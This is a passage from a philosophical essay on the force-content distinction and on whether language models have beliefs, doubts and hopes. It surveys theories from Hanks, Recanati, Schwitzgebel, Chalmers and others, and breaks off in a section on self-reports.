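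Reiland's reply about negation seems to me the hardest to answer. We don't hold an actor to his lines, because we know he is acting. But when someone denies that Mars has ice, it is not credible that she also judges that it has ice and that we merely overlook the inconsistency. In *Varieties of cancellation*, Hanks argues that we shouldn't look for one explanation of every kind of cancellation, because each kind has its own. That is a fair answer to someone who demands a general theory, but it still leaves negation in need of an explanation.

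Reiland proposes keeping committal predication and dropping cancellation. He distinguishes performing an act from grasping it. A cook can think through how to make dough, and properly understand what pouring, adding and mixing contribute, without making any. To do this, she must have the ability to make dough. In the same way, someone who denies that there is ice at the poles grasps the act of judging that there is, without performing it, and predicates untruth of that act. The proposition is then the *object* of her thought. Similarly, fearing a proposition because of what people might do if they accepted it differs from fearing that it is true.

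If this is right, a thinker can have a content in mind without judging it, but only if she could have judged it. *Grasping a Proposition and Cancellation* (2023) argues that Reiland will still need cancellation for acts of representing something without committing to it. Stories seem to be an obvious case where this difficulty would arise.

### Pretending to assert

François Recanati defends Hanks by distinguishing two senses of "force", following R. M. Hare. The *tropic* shows what kind of act a sentence is fit for. The second half of "If it rains, the streets get wet" is assertoric in this sense, and the second half of "If it rains, close the door!" is imperative. The *neustic* is the speaker's actual commitment. Recanati thinks that an if-clause keeps its tropic but loses its neustic, and that the tropic is enough to unify the content.

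He explains the missing commitment as simulation. If Bert calls Alex an idiot, and Alex answers, "I am an idiot. Very nice of you", Alex echoes Bert's assertion without making it. A storyteller likewise simulates the assertions of a narrator who is telling known facts.

García-Carpintero accepts Recanati's appeal to simulated assertion for irony and for novels with a narrator, but sees no reason to extend it to everything else. Most films have no one who pretends to be showing us the events. A philosopher who asks us to imagine something presents the content to us directly. People don't seem to notice themselves simulating an assertion when they understand the "if" clause of a conditional, and Recanati offers no psychological evidence that they do it without noticing.

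Fiction also raises a difficulty for Hanks, who says that an actor cannot make his lines into real assertions without leaving the play. García-Carpintero cites a passage from Karen Joy Fowler's novel *We Are All Completely Beside Ourselves*. It reports that the men who released two dolphins from the University of Hawaii in 1977 argued in court that dolphins are persons. The passage is part of the story, but because the novel is serious and realistic, it is also natural to read the passage as a statement of fact, and a reader could reasonably complain if it were false. So Fowler makes an assertion without leaving the fiction. Recanati can allow for this, since a person can simulate an act by really performing it, as an actor playing a drinker might drink real whisky.

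García-Carpintero holds that a speaker's intentions help determine whether a convention applies. British law requires people to drive on the left, but a film crew with permission can suspend the rule to shoot a scene set in America. Similarly, Fowler can suspend the usual rules of assertion for most of her sentences and restore them for one. García-Carpintero adds that neither Hanks nor Recanati can easily say this. If a theory explains contents by acts of predication, and then explains what those acts amount to by the speaker's intentions, it still needs an account of the contents of those intentions.

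He does think that contents depend on assertion in a weaker way, and he uses two definitions to explain how:

- *x* depends *specifically* on *y* if and only if, necessarily, given the nature of *x*, if *x* exists then *y* exists.
- *x* depends *generically* on the Fs if and only if, necessarily, given the nature of *x*, if *x* exists then there are some Fs.

García-Carpintero reads Hanks as claiming specific dependence, the view that each proposition has a particular kind of committal act built into it. The Frege-Geach argument counts against specific dependence but is compatible with generic dependence, the view that there would be no contents if nobody ever asserted anything, although a given content can occur without anyone asserting it. Words get their meanings from sentences that people use to make assertions, and speakers can then combine those words into sentences that no one has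 asserted.

### Force as something represented

Schmitz, in *Force, content and the varieties of unity*, agrees with Hanks that nothing without force is true or false, but thinks that force has a content of its own. "Frank closed the door" and "Close the door, Frank!" share only something like "Frank close door", which is not yet true, false, obeyed or disobeyed. Speakers complete it with a verb form, word order or tone of voice, and so present themselves as knowing what is the case or what to do. This would explain why "It is raining, but I don't know that it is" sounds wrong even though both halves could be true.

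In an earlier version of the paper, Schmitz gives another reason to deny that the shared part is true or false. We call beliefs and assertions true, but not intentions or orders, which would be odd if every intention contained a true or false proposition. Searle could reply that a whole needn't share the properties of its parts, just as we don't call a car combustible because there is petrol in the tank. Still, the point exposes an assumption in Searle's scheme that the shared content succeeds in the way a belief does, by being true.

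Schmitz explains conditionals, questions and fictions as *higher-level acts*. Someone who says "If it rains, close the door!" performs an act of conditionalising on an assertion and an order, which suspends her commitment to the assertion. The if-clause remains assertoric, because the speaker has to establish that it is raining before she can draw the conclusion. Ordering somebody to make it rain would not entitle her to draw it, even if that person could obey. Schmitz therefore distinguishes commitment *in* an act from commitment *to* it. The if-clause presents the position of someone who knows that it is raining, but the speaker doesn't occupy that position, much as the novelist represents Anna's doubt without holding it.

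Moltmann, in *Truthmaking, Satisfaction and the Force-Content Distinction*, gives up the idea that people have attitudes to propositions. She starts instead from *attitudinal objects*, which include claims, beliefs, hopes, requests and promises. These differ from acts. If Mary follows an instruction to make a false claim, her act of claiming is correct but the claim is not. They also differ from propositions because the force or attitude is part of what they are, so we say that a claim is true, a hope is fulfilled and an invitation is accepted.

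Part of her evidence comes from sentences that ought to be acceptable if attitudes shared their contents. "John hoped what Mary claimed, that it would rain" sounds wrong. If "that it would rain" simply named a proposition, John could hope it and Mary could claim it. Moltmann treats the clause as a description of the hope or the claim, which states what would satisfy it. Let pos(*d*) be the set of situations or actions that satisfy an attitudinal object *d*, and neg(*d*) the set that violates it. Then the clause "that S" is true of *d* if and only if

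pos(*d*) = pos(S), and if neg(*d*) is not empty, neg(*d*) = neg(S).

The condition on neg(*d*) is there because some attitudinal objects have no violators. For example, a guest can break a promise to come to dinner, but she can't violate an invitation by turning it down.

John's hope and Mary's claim can still have the same satisfiers, and in that sense the same content. But Moltmann denies that they are made up of a content and a force, and they can have the same satisfiers without sharing a component. An investigator who found that a model's hope would be fulfilled in the same circumstances in which its belief would be true would therefore not have found a shared component.

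The linguistic evidence has limits. Moltmann accepts sentences such as "John knows what Mary only suspects", which she has to explain by special features of the context. Evidence about which reports sound right in English also bears only indirectly on how a brain or a network realises a hope. Moltmann leaves it to the philosophy of mind to explain how attitudinal objects come to have satisfaction conditions.

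### Putting a doubt or a hope into the content

We can also ask whether an attitude might really be part of the content. "I doubt that there are intelligent beings on Mars" and "It is improbable that there are intelligent beings on Mars" often serve the same purpose in conversation. On the simplest account, the doubt is a low credence, such as 0.02, in the proposition p that there are intelligent beings on Mars. Someone who believes that p is improbable has a different attitude, belief, to a different proposition, which is about the probability of p.

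A person can have a credence of 0.5 in something without believing that its chance is 0.5. If Anna is given a bent coin and isn't told which side the bend favours, her credence that it will land heads is 0.5, but she is sure that the chance of heads is not 0.5. She may believe that heads is 0.5 probable *on her evidence*, but having a credence doesn't require a belief of that kind, since a small child can doubt that there is a monster under the bed without having any beliefs about evidence.

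Trying to put all of a person's doubt into the content of her belief also leads to a regress. If Anna believes that the probability of Martians is 0.02, she may believe it firmly or hesitantly. We could add her hesitation to the content, so that she believes it is *probably* the case that the probability is 0.02, but she may be more or less confident of that too. At some point she must simply be confident to some degree, without representing how confident she is, so some of her doubt always remains in the attitude.

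The Frege-Geach argument offers a way to tell content from attitude. "If it is improbable that there are intelligent beings on Mars, we should send a geologist" makes sense from someone who has no doubt that Mars is inhabited. The improbability is part of the content, so it can go into the if-clause. If she begins "If I doubt that there are intelligent beings on Mars...", she supposes that she has a doubt but does not express one. Likewise, when a model writes "It is improbable", it makes a claim about Martians and probabilities, which it could repeat from an astronomy textbook whatever its own credence.

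On a common analysis, a person hopes that p if and only if she desires that p and her credence in p is strictly between 0 and 1. This explains why nobody hopes for what she takes to be certain or impossible. But someone who despairs can meet the same conditions. Suppose two sisters are waiting for news of a climber. Both desperately want him to be alive and put the chance that he is at one in twenty. One keeps her phone charged and makes up his bed, while the other has started to plan the funeral. It is natural to say that the first hopes and the second despairs, although they have the same desire and the same credence.

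The sisters' credence and desire about the climber don't distinguish them, but a defender of the analysis could look for a difference elsewhere in their beliefs and desires. Perhaps the second sister wants above all to avoid having her expectations raised again. David Lewis hoped that all the attitudes would reduce to degrees of belief and desire in some way like this. If they do, an investigator who knew a model's credences and the strength of all its desires could work out what it hoped for and what it despaired of. If they don't, the investigator would also need to know how the model treated the slim chance, such as whether it planned for it. Even if Lewis's reduction succeeded, it would leave two attitudes, belief and desire, each a matter of degree, and would not turn attitudes into contents.

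In *Beliefs as Self-Verifying Fictions*, Mendelovici treats the attitude itself as something represented. On her view, a belief that P might represent that P is the case, and a desire that P might represent that P is good. Finer differences, such as between predicting something and tentatively accepting it, would also be differences in content.

Mendelovici sees that this raises the question of what we do when we merely represent P. If we only entertain P, then someone who represents that P is true only entertains that thought, and adding more content of this sort will never make her believe anything. Mendelovici concludes that we must accept P by default when we represent it. To merely entertain P, a thinker has to add something that withdraws the commitment, perhaps by representing "P, which may not be true".

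So even on Mendelovici's view, one attitude, acceptance, can play its role without being represented, and she agrees with Hanks that non-commitment requires something extra. She then faces a version of his problem, because a person who thinks "if P then Q" represents P without accepting it. Desire raises another difficulty, because someone can accept that exercise would be good for her without wanting to exercise. Mendelovici might say that this person represents the wrong sort of goodness, and she allows that attitudes may also differ in the roles they play in a person's thinking. But an engineer who found "war is good" in a system would still want to know whether the system was disposed to act on it.

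### One sentence in a conditional, a story and an answer

Suppose a user is writing a story about settlers on Mars and asks a model to help with it and to say whether there is really ice at the planet's poles. The model first discusses the plot and writes, "If there is ice at the poles of Mars, your settlers could melt it for water." It then drafts an opening in which the narrator says, "There is ice at the poles of Mars, and Anna had come to mine it." Finally, it answers the user's question, "Yes, there is ice at the poles of Mars." The table applies each position to these three occurrences of p, assuming that the model is the kind of thing that can commit itself. A few entries extend a position to cases its author doesn't discuss.

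| Position | In the conditional | In the story | In the plain answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frege, Geach, Searle | Commitment to the conditional; p has no force | No commitment; the model expresses p without asserting it | Commitment to p |
| Hanks | The model predicates, but the context cancels the commitment to p | The same; it cannot assert p without leaving the story | Commitment to p |
| Recanati | A simulated assertion of p | A simulated assertion by the narrator, which may also be a real one | Commitment to p |
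| García-Carpintero | Commitment to the conditional, with no need for simulation | Commitment to p if intentions and genre make the sentence an assertion | Commitment to p |
| Reiland | The model grasps p and commits itself only to the conditional | It could grasp p without judging it, though critics think he needs cancellation | Commitment to p |
| Schmitz | An assertoric clause to which the model suspends commitment | A pretended assertion | The model presents itself as knowing that p |
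| Moltmann | One conditional claim, and no claim that p | A claim made by the narrator | A claim that is true if there is ice |
| Mendelovici | Something must take back the default acceptance of p | The same, perhaps by representing that p may not be true | Acceptance of p, by default |

According to Schmitz, a model that states the conditional commits itself to affirming that settlers could get water if it affirms that there is ice, and to denying that there is ice if it denies that they could get water. Nobody holds that it also commits itself to p. A user can check later in the same conversation whether the model meets its commitment. If it then said that there is ice and that the settlers could not melt it, it would have violated this commitment, even though it asserted neither half of the conditional when it stated it.

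The positions differ most over the story. Suppose the user copied the sentence about ice into a school essay and it turned out to be false. According to Hanks, she would have no complaint against the story, since nothing in it was an assertion. For García-Carpintero, the answer would depend on the genre and the writer's intentions, since a realistic novel about Martian settlement might well inform its readers about Martian ice. But with a model it is unclear whose intentions count, since the user asked for the story, the developers trained the model to write such things, and the model may or may not have intentions.

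The positions agree that the model commits itself to p in the plain answer, but it may do so without believing p. A liar who says that there is ice at the poles commits herself as fully as an honest speaker does, and on Searle's scheme she has performed the speech act without having the mental state that it expresses. If the model can't take a position on anything, it doesn't commit itself to p either, and on Hanks's theory it hasn't predicated anything of Mars. On generic dependence, the model's sentence may still have a content, because people make assertions with the same words. The user could then learn from the answer that there is ice on Mars, much as she could learn the temperature from a thermometer that displays it in words, even though the thermometer has no beliefs.

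## What theories of belief require of a language model

Suppose a model says, when it is not writing fiction, that there is ice at the poles of Mars. Whether it believes this depends partly on what the model is like and partly on what a belief is. Some philosophers look for beliefs in a system's stored contents, some in its dispositions, and some in the account that makes best sense of its behaviour. A theory that covers models should also explain what would make the same system doubt or hope that there is ice. Chalmers remarks that research on AI systems has paid little attention to attitudes other than belief and knowledge.

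### Stored contents and what the system does with them

*Representationalists* hold that a subject believes that P if it has an inner representation that has P as its content and plays the causal role of a belief. If a representation with the same content played the role of a desire, the subject would desire that P. Philosophers often picture belief and desire as two boxes in the head containing cards with sentences on them. Anna stops looking for water if "The settlers have water" is in her belief box, and starts looking if it is in her desire box.

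On this picture, content and attitude are realised separately, the content by the card and the attitude by the box. The box stands for whatever the system does with the card, and it need not be a place.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, quote three conditions from Jerry Fodor, the best-known defender of this view. A psychological theory posits beliefs and desires if it posits states that

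- have contents we can evaluate, for example as true or false;
- have causal powers; and
- largely conform to commonsense psychology, such as the rule that people tend to do what they think will get them what they want.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models at least have representations. Their main example is a small model trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without being given the rules or shown a board. Researchers used a probe to predict from the model's activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When they altered the activations to change the probe's output for a square, the model chose moves that suited the altered board. The model also made legal moves after an opening move left out of its training games.

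A belief can also be false, so a theory of belief needs to explain how a representation could be wrong. In Millière and Buckner's example, flies usually cause a certain state in a frog's brain, but bees sometimes cause it too. If the state represented whatever caused it, it would represent *fly or bee* and would never be mistaken. Many philosophers answer that the state represents what it has the function of detecting, and that a history of selection gives it this function. For a language model, training could take the place of natural selection. Posttraining that rewards factual accuracy might give some states the function of tracking the world, though next-word prediction looks like the wrong kind of training for this. A state with that function would fit belief better than hope, since a hope isn't defective when the facts don't match it.

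Sceptics about representation in language models sometimes compare them to an octopus that has only ever intercepted messages between people on land. They say the octopus would not represent catapults, however well it predicted the next message about one. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a capable enough octopus could form hypotheses about what produced the messages, as scientists do about things too small to see. They concede that there is little direct evidence that models form explicit hypotheses of this kind.

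Even if language models have representations, that isn't enough for them to have beliefs. The Othello model's representation of the board guides its next move, which is part of what a belief would do. But nobody has shown that the model can also have a board position as a goal, or suppose one to see what would follow. Goldstein and Levinstein therefore leave open whether models have beliefs and desires. They think the answer depends on whether a model's output is stable enough to be best explained as the pursuit of goals, and they find models' behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive.

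### Dispositions and belief*

*Dispositionalists* identify a belief with a pattern of dispositions to act and react. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel describes someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous. She says so if asked, shudders at the sight of them, and thinks less of a friend's taste for buying a pair. She won't wear them, though she might put some on to get rid of a suitor. Schwitzgebel thinks the belief is nothing more than this pattern, just as being an extravert is nothing more than acting and reacting as extraverts do. Extraverts have brains that produce the pattern, but a creature with the same pattern and a very different brain would also be an extravert.

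On this view, believing that there is ice on Mars is a different pattern from hoping that there is. Both patterns concern the same proposition, but the system doesn't need a part that they share. Content and attitude can vary independently without being realised separately.

Schwitzgebel counts dispositions to have conscious experiences as part of the pattern. To discuss machines without deciding whether they are conscious, he defines *belief\**, which leaves the experiences out. Roughly, a language model believes* that P if

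- it consistently affirms P when someone asks about it directly;
- it often writes things that agree with P when P is relevant to another subject;
- it rarely denies P, says that it doesn't know whether P, or denies what plainly follows from P;
- it commonly draws the obvious conclusions from P and its other beliefs* when they matter to what it is about to write; and
- these dispositions are fairly stable unless it meets new evidence against P.

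When Schwitzgebel tried this in March 2025, he judged that models probably believed* that Paris is the capital of France. But ChatGPT 4.5 kept changing its answer about whether waffles are better than eggs. When he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, it first answered iron, gave iron cobalt's atomic number, and then concluded that the answer was cobalt. Their developers have since replaced both models, so these failures are weak evidence about current ones. Schwitzgebel expects the boundary between a model's beliefs* and its wavering to remain vague, and he recommends ascribing a belief* whenever doing so is accurate enough for the purpose at hand.

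We can write similar conditions for other attitudes. A model that doubted* that there was ice at the poles would tell settlers to bring water and would attach warnings to any plan that relied on the ice. A model that hoped* for ice would also avoid relying on it, but would favour missions that might find some and treat a positive result as good news. A model that can only write has few ways to show hope other than writing about it. If it could also order satellite images, an observer would have more evidence.

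Ned Block's imaginary machine, which Millière and Buckner discuss in another context, is a difficult case for dispositionalists. It holds an intelligent conversation by looking up every reply in a huge table. If belief* is only a matter of dispositions, the machine has beliefs*, although it only matches strings. Schwitzgebel accepts this sort of consequence, saying that on behaviour-based views even a lump of balsa wood would have beliefs if it always acted as a believer does. He defends the broader approach by asking why we care what people believe. Suppose we reserved "belief" for creatures with our internal architecture and called the same dispositions in other creatures "schmelief". We would soon need a word for what the two have in common, and we would use it more than either. This is a good reply if we want to know what a system will do, but a weaker one if we also want to know why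 it does it. Actual language models are not lookup tables, since they produce a great deal of text that is not in their training data.

The condition about evidence raises another problem. The philosopher Grace Helton argues that a subject has a belief only if the subject ought to revise it in response to strong counter-evidence, and that this obligation requires the ability to revise it. A model's weights don't change while people use it, but Goldstein and Levinstein reply that the model can still learn from what a user tells it during a conversation. If so, Helton's argument allows a model to have occurrent beliefs in its activations, though the unchanging contents of its weights might not count as beliefs.

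### Beliefs and desires as a package

*Interpretivists* hold that a system has the attitudes that best explain its behaviour as rational. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote Daniel Dennett's remark that a system we can predict well in this way is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". Dennett adds that treating the system as an agent has to explain more than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does, which is meant to exclude things like thermometers. Donald Davidson thought that an interpreter who starts from nothing has to work out what a speaker believes and what her words mean at the same time, using only her behaviour. David Lewis allowed the interpreter to use every physical fact about the speaker, which, as Chalmers points out, lets evidence about internal mechanisms count. Nobody has all the physical facts about a human being, but an interpreter can come close with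 a neural network.

Robert Stalnaker defines belief and desire in terms of each other, so on his account having one requires having the other. Someone who desires that P is disposed to do what would help make P true, provided that her beliefs are correct. Someone who believes that P is disposed to do what would help get her what she desires, provided that P and her other beliefs are correct.

Suppose a model controls a rover and sends it to the north pole of Mars to drill. The model might believe there is ice there and want to find it, or believe the pole is dry and want to waste the mission's fuel. Either pair of attitudes would explain the trip. An interpreter who knew what the model wanted could work out what it believed, but she can't work out either from the trip alone. She needs to see what else the model does, such as whether it sends the rover to places that everyone knows are dry.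 So for an interpretivist, attitudes and contents can vary independently, but nobody can identify a single attitude without making assumptions about others.

### The argument from new names

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, use interpretivism to argue that models have attitudes. They begin with the opposing view, that a language model is a tool for passing on what people have written, like a library or a photocopier. If a page about Shakespeare blows into a faulty photocopier, the copy still refers to Shakespeare because it is causally connected to what the author wrote. They think this view can explain more than its critics suppose. On this view, a model can even write meaningful new sentences, because it takes its words from human text and reliably combines them as intelligible text does.

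They then asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, to choose a historical person, invent an unrelated name for that person, and give facts about them without revealing who it was. It described "Marion Starlight", who was born in the eighteenth century, sat on the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. This is evidently Robespierre, but presumably nobody had called him "Marion Starlight" before. If the name refers to him, the reference can't come from earlier uses of the name.

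A defender of the library view could look for the source in the intentions of other people, and Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates:

- People who rated the model's answers in training might have supplied the connection. But Lederman and Mahowald expect that models without this training could do the task well enough too.
- The developers might have intended its words to have their usual meanings, as the maker of a thermometer intends its readings to be temperatures. But then the same model would produce meaningless text if its developers had built it only to measure the probabilities of sentences.
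- The user might have intended the new name to refer to whoever fitted the description. But the name would seem to refer to Robespierre even if a random process had happened to generate the prompt.
- The reader might give the name its reference. Lederman and Mahowald think this is the best option for the library view, but it makes it hard to explain why a sentence that the wind blew into the sand would not be just as meaningful.

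A simpler explanation is that the model intended the name to stand for Robespierre. That would also predict its answers to further questions, such as where Marion Starlight was born. Lederman and Mahowald do not assume that interpretivism is true. They argue that anyone who gives it some credence should become more confident that models have attitudes. If I is interpretivism, A the claim that models have attitudes, and E the evidence from new names, and if E affects neither the credence in I nor the credence in A on other theories, then

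P(A given E) − P(A) = P(I) × [P(A given I and E) − P(A given I)].

Suppose someone has a credence of 0.3 in interpretivism, and the evidence raises her credence in A given interpretivism from 0.5 to 0.8. Her overall credence in A should rise by 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09.

Critics can reject Lederman and Mahowald's assumption that the new name "Marion Starlight" refers. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* argues that models can't plausibly have the intentions that literal meaning requires, although readers can still acquire true beliefs from the models' outputs. Lederman and Mahowald could drop the assumption that the name refers and rely only on how well the supposed intention predicts the model's answers, but then the name would be no more important than any other behaviour that is easy to predict by supposing an intention.

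It is also unclear which attitude the example supports attributing to the model. The model might intend "Marion Starlight" to refer to Robespierre, or it might only represent that a player in a guessing game would use the name for him. Both hypotheses predict the same answers during the game, and Lederman and Mahowald acknowledge that some philosophers would explain the behaviour by representations more generic than beliefs and intentions.

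### From answering to believing

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever don't begin with a theory of belief. Millière and Buckner summarise their argument, which has roughly these steps:

1. We have a reliable everyday practice of recognising when someone answers a question.
2. When we apply it to models, it leads us to say literally that they answer questions.
3. So we have good initial reason to think that they do.
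4. Answering a question makes sense as an action only if whoever answers has beliefs and intentions.
5. So our reason to think that models answer questions is also a reason to think that they have beliefs and intentions.

A critic who doubts that models have beliefs can also use the fourth step against the argument, concluding that models don't really answer questions and only produce text that serves as an answer, much as a departure board shows when the next train leaves. Cappelen and Dever reply to several reasons for such doubts, including the claims that models have no body, no concept of truth and no way to update their beliefs on evidence. The argument therefore depends on those replies as well as on our everyday use of "answer".

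The argument offers a way to tell attitudes apart, since different acts presuppose different attitudes. Asking a question usually presupposes wanting to know the answer, and promising presupposes an intention. But liars also answer questions, so answering is only defeasible evidence of a particular belief.

### Refusal and make-believe

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) thinks that our everyday practice of attributing beliefs is unreliable for language models. Models seem more human as they get better at mimicking human language, and words like "knows", "believes" and "thinks" reinforce the impression. He recommends regularly reminding ourselves how these systems work. He argues that we ordinarily apply the concept of belief to creatures that interact with the world and can check their beliefs against it, and that a bare language model does neither.

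Goldstein and Levinstein reply to sceptics of this kind that human thinking also involves much pattern recognition, and that representing the world helps a system predict text about it. This doesn't fully answer Shanahan, who holds that believing something differs from repeating it partly because beliefs are answerable to the world. A representation that the system can never check might therefore still not be a belief. But his objection is weaker against a chatbot that can look something up and correct itself.

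*Fictionalists* keep the ordinary way of talking but deny that it is literally true. *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory 2023) argues that a chatbot's output is literally meaningless but has meaning within a game of make-believe. If children pretend that tree stumps are bears, finding a stump counts as discovering a bear in their game. Similarly, a user who pretends that a chatbot is telling her something can learn from the text on the screen, as a scientist learns from an instrument.

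If we pretend that a model doubts there is ice, we expect different behaviour from it than if we pretend it hopes there is. If our expectations keep coming true, something about the model must explain the difference. A fictionalist can agree, since the stumps are also real when children pretend that tree stumps are bears, and still deny that the difference is one between doubt and hope. But she must then explain what a real doubt has that the model's state lacks.

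### Whether belief requires consciousness

The model's state might lack conscious experience. Schwitzgebel asks us to imagine someone who acts as if plaid dungarees were hideous but feels delight whenever she sees a pair. We would hesitate to say that she believes they are hideous. He concludes that a system with no experiences could be at best a borderline believer, even if it had every belief* we could ask for.

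Against this, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that if intelligent aliens visited us, we could know that they had beliefs and desires while still wondering whether they were conscious. They also cite Timothy Schroeder's point that a desire is still a desire when it is outside consciousness. Schwitzgebel could accept Schroeder's point, because he requires only dispositions to have experiences, which a sleeping person still has. The aliens are a harder case for him. He could say that we would be assuming they were conscious, or that we would know only that they had beliefs*.

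Consciousness may matter more for some attitudes than for others. On the hedonic theory of desire, to desire that P is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems that P. If this theory is right and models feel nothing, no model desires that there be life on Mars. On the common analysis, hope involves desire, so no model would hope for life on Mars either, though a model might still believe or doubt that it exists. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini find the hedonic theory doubtful, since someone could want to do her duty and take no pleasure in it.

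### Generalized attitudes and quasi-beliefs

Chalmers suspects that the word "belief" covers several notions and that the dispute about which one is really belief is partly verbal. He avoids the dispute by using *generalized propositional attitudes*, which even a thermostat can have. These may not match any familiar attitude, and their contents can be map-like instead of sentence-like. But he expects them to keep the rule that a system tends to act in ways it takes to be means of achieving its goals, because attitude reports would otherwise be of little use for predicting what the system will do.

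In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers introduces *quasi-beliefs*. A system quasi-believes that P if an appropriate method of interpretation would assign it the belief that P based on its behaviour. Interpretivists offer this condition as a theory of belief, but Chalmers uses it only to define a new term. Quasi-desires are defined the same way. If a model quasi-believes that a certain reply would be most helpful, and quasi-desires to be helpful, it will tend to give that reply.

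*On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) objects that ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that mostly turned users' statements into questions, could be said to quasi-desire to know more about them. A current model seems to differ from ELIZA in more than degree, and the new term does not explain how. Chalmers need not claim that it does. A quasi-belief might be a real belief or fall well short of one, and we would need a theory of belief to determine which.

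Quasi-beliefs don't solve the problem of the rover either. If two pairs of attitudes explain a model's behaviour equally well, calling them quasi-attitudes doesn't help us choose between them. An interpreter still needs evidence from more behaviour or from inside the system, or a rule for preferring one interpretation.

### Networks without separate beliefs

William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argued in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990) that some neural networks have no beliefs of the sort we ordinarily ascribe to people. We think of beliefs as separate from one another, so a person can forget one fact and remember the rest. We also think that someone with two reasons to travel to the pole, to collect ice and to visit a friend, might act on only one of them.

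Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) trained a small network to classify sixteen propositions, such as that dogs have fur, as true or false. The same weights stored all sixteen, and no weight or group of weights stored only the fact about dogs. So it made no sense to ask which stored proposition had caused a particular answer. They concluded that if human memory works this way, people have no beliefs either.

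Chalmers replies that a system can have propositional attitudes even if nobody could find them among the basic parts of its architecture. Schwitzgebel's dispositionalism explains how. We can say that a glass broke because it was fragile, although it has no separate part that is its fragility. In the same way, Anna can travel because she wants to collect ice, even if no separate part of her brain is that desire. To find out which reason moved her, we can ask whether she would still have gone if her friend had been away. A representationalist who thinks that each belief has to be a distinct state with its own causal powers can't give this reply.

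The conclusion about networks may also be too general. Chalmers describes a study in which researchers edited a middle layer of a language model so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. This suggests the model stored this fact at least partly apart from others. But the edit was fragile. When the prompt began with Rome and asked the model to name a tower there, it didn't mention the Eiffel Tower.

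Ramsey, Stich and Garon asked whether beliefs are separate from each other, which is a different question from whether an attitude is separate from its content. A network could store each fact in its own place and still use unrelated states for believing and hoping that the fact holds. It could also spread all its facts across the same weights and have a single mechanism that determines whether it relies on a content or pursues it.

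### When a program supplies the attitude

In a *language agent*, a conventional program surrounds a language model and gives it files for its memories and plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that the program gives the sentences in these files their roles by specifying how the model uses them to choose what to do. An engineer could therefore build the two boxes literally, as files. If she wrote "The settlers have water" in a memory file, the agent would rely on it, whereas if she wrote the same sentence in a plan file as a goal, the agent would try to make it true. Content and attitude would then be realised separately, the content by the sentence and the attitude by the file it is in.

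Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's main example is a group of agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023 to live in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent records what it observes in a file called a memory stream, asks a language model to draw general conclusions from the entries, and uses them to plan its day. One agent started with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It met and invited every resident, and asked what activities they would like. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that such agents have beliefs and desires on most leading theories. An interpretivist could hardly explain those conversations without mentioning the party, and a representationalist can read the relevant sentences in the agent's files.

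These agents store beliefs and desires in a single memory stream, rather than keeping the same sentence in separate belief and desire boxes. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini identify an agent's belief that P with a sentence in the stream that states P, and its desire that P with a sentence in the stream that states "You desire that P". The attitude word is part of the sentence's content. By itself, a sentence such as "You desire that there be a party" only represents the agent as desiring a party, as a novelist might represent a character. If the agent does have that desire, this is because the language model responds to the sentence by planning a party; without that response, the agent would have only a description of a desire.

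### Whose attitude it would be

Each theory also requires a subject that holds the attitude, and the weights are one candidate. Goldstein and Levinstein treat questions about representation as mainly about the underlying language model, and questions about dispositions to act as mainly about the chatbot built on it. The same weights can serve thousands of conversations at once. The chatbot may write in some that it doubts there are Martians and in others that it hopes there are, and it would be odd to ascribe all those attitudes to the weights. But the weights are a more plausible subject for a lasting belief if the answer stays the same in almost every conversation, as it does for the capital of France.

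Chalmers favours a virtual entity that is tied to a single conversation and distinct from both the abstract model and the hardware. Different computers may produce successive replies in that conversation. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* explains his view by comparing the entity to an online shopping cart, which is real and persists while the customer shops, even though many computers around the world may run it.

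*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* reports Jonathan Birch's argument that because several language models may help to produce one character in a single conversation, there is no lasting subject with a mind, only a character that the user imagines. The paper defends the character against this argument. An online shopping cart can persist without staying on one machine, but it only has to keep a list. If a company switched models halfway through a conversation, the transcript would survive, but a doubt that depended on the first model's weights might be lost.

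The Assistant character differs from both the weights and the conversation. It can appear in many conversations, and one conversation can include other characters. Shanahan adds that a model may be playing a distribution of characters at once rather than a single fixed one. Early in a conversation, the text might fit both an Assistant that doubts there is life on Mars and one that hopes there is. If so, there may be no fact about which attitude the Assistant has until further replies rule one out.

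Before an experimenter can interpret her results, she has to decide whether she is attributing an attitude to the weights, to the Assistant, or to the model within a single conversation. Conflicting answers about Mars from a hundred separate conversations would count against a stable attitude in the weights or in the Assistant, but not against a stable attitude within each conversation. To test for the latter, she would have to ask repeatedly within the same conversation.

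## Self-reports and the experiments on their accuracy

Suppose the experimenter asks the model the same question ten times in one conversation, and each time it writes, "I doubt that there are intelligent beings on Mars." The answer is stable, but she still has to decide how to interpret it and whether anything besides the model's knowledge of how people write led to it.

### Three readings of "I doubt"

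The sentence might *express* a doubt, as "Surely not!" does. An expression of doubt is neither true nor false, but it is appropriate only if the model doubts that there are Martians.

The sentence might instead *state* that the model doubts. Its truth then depends on whether the model has the doubt, not on what Mars is like. On Husserl's final account of wish sentences, "I wish" always involves a judgement of this kind. In ordinary talk people seem to use "I doubt it" for both purposes at once, and listeners rarely need to separate them.

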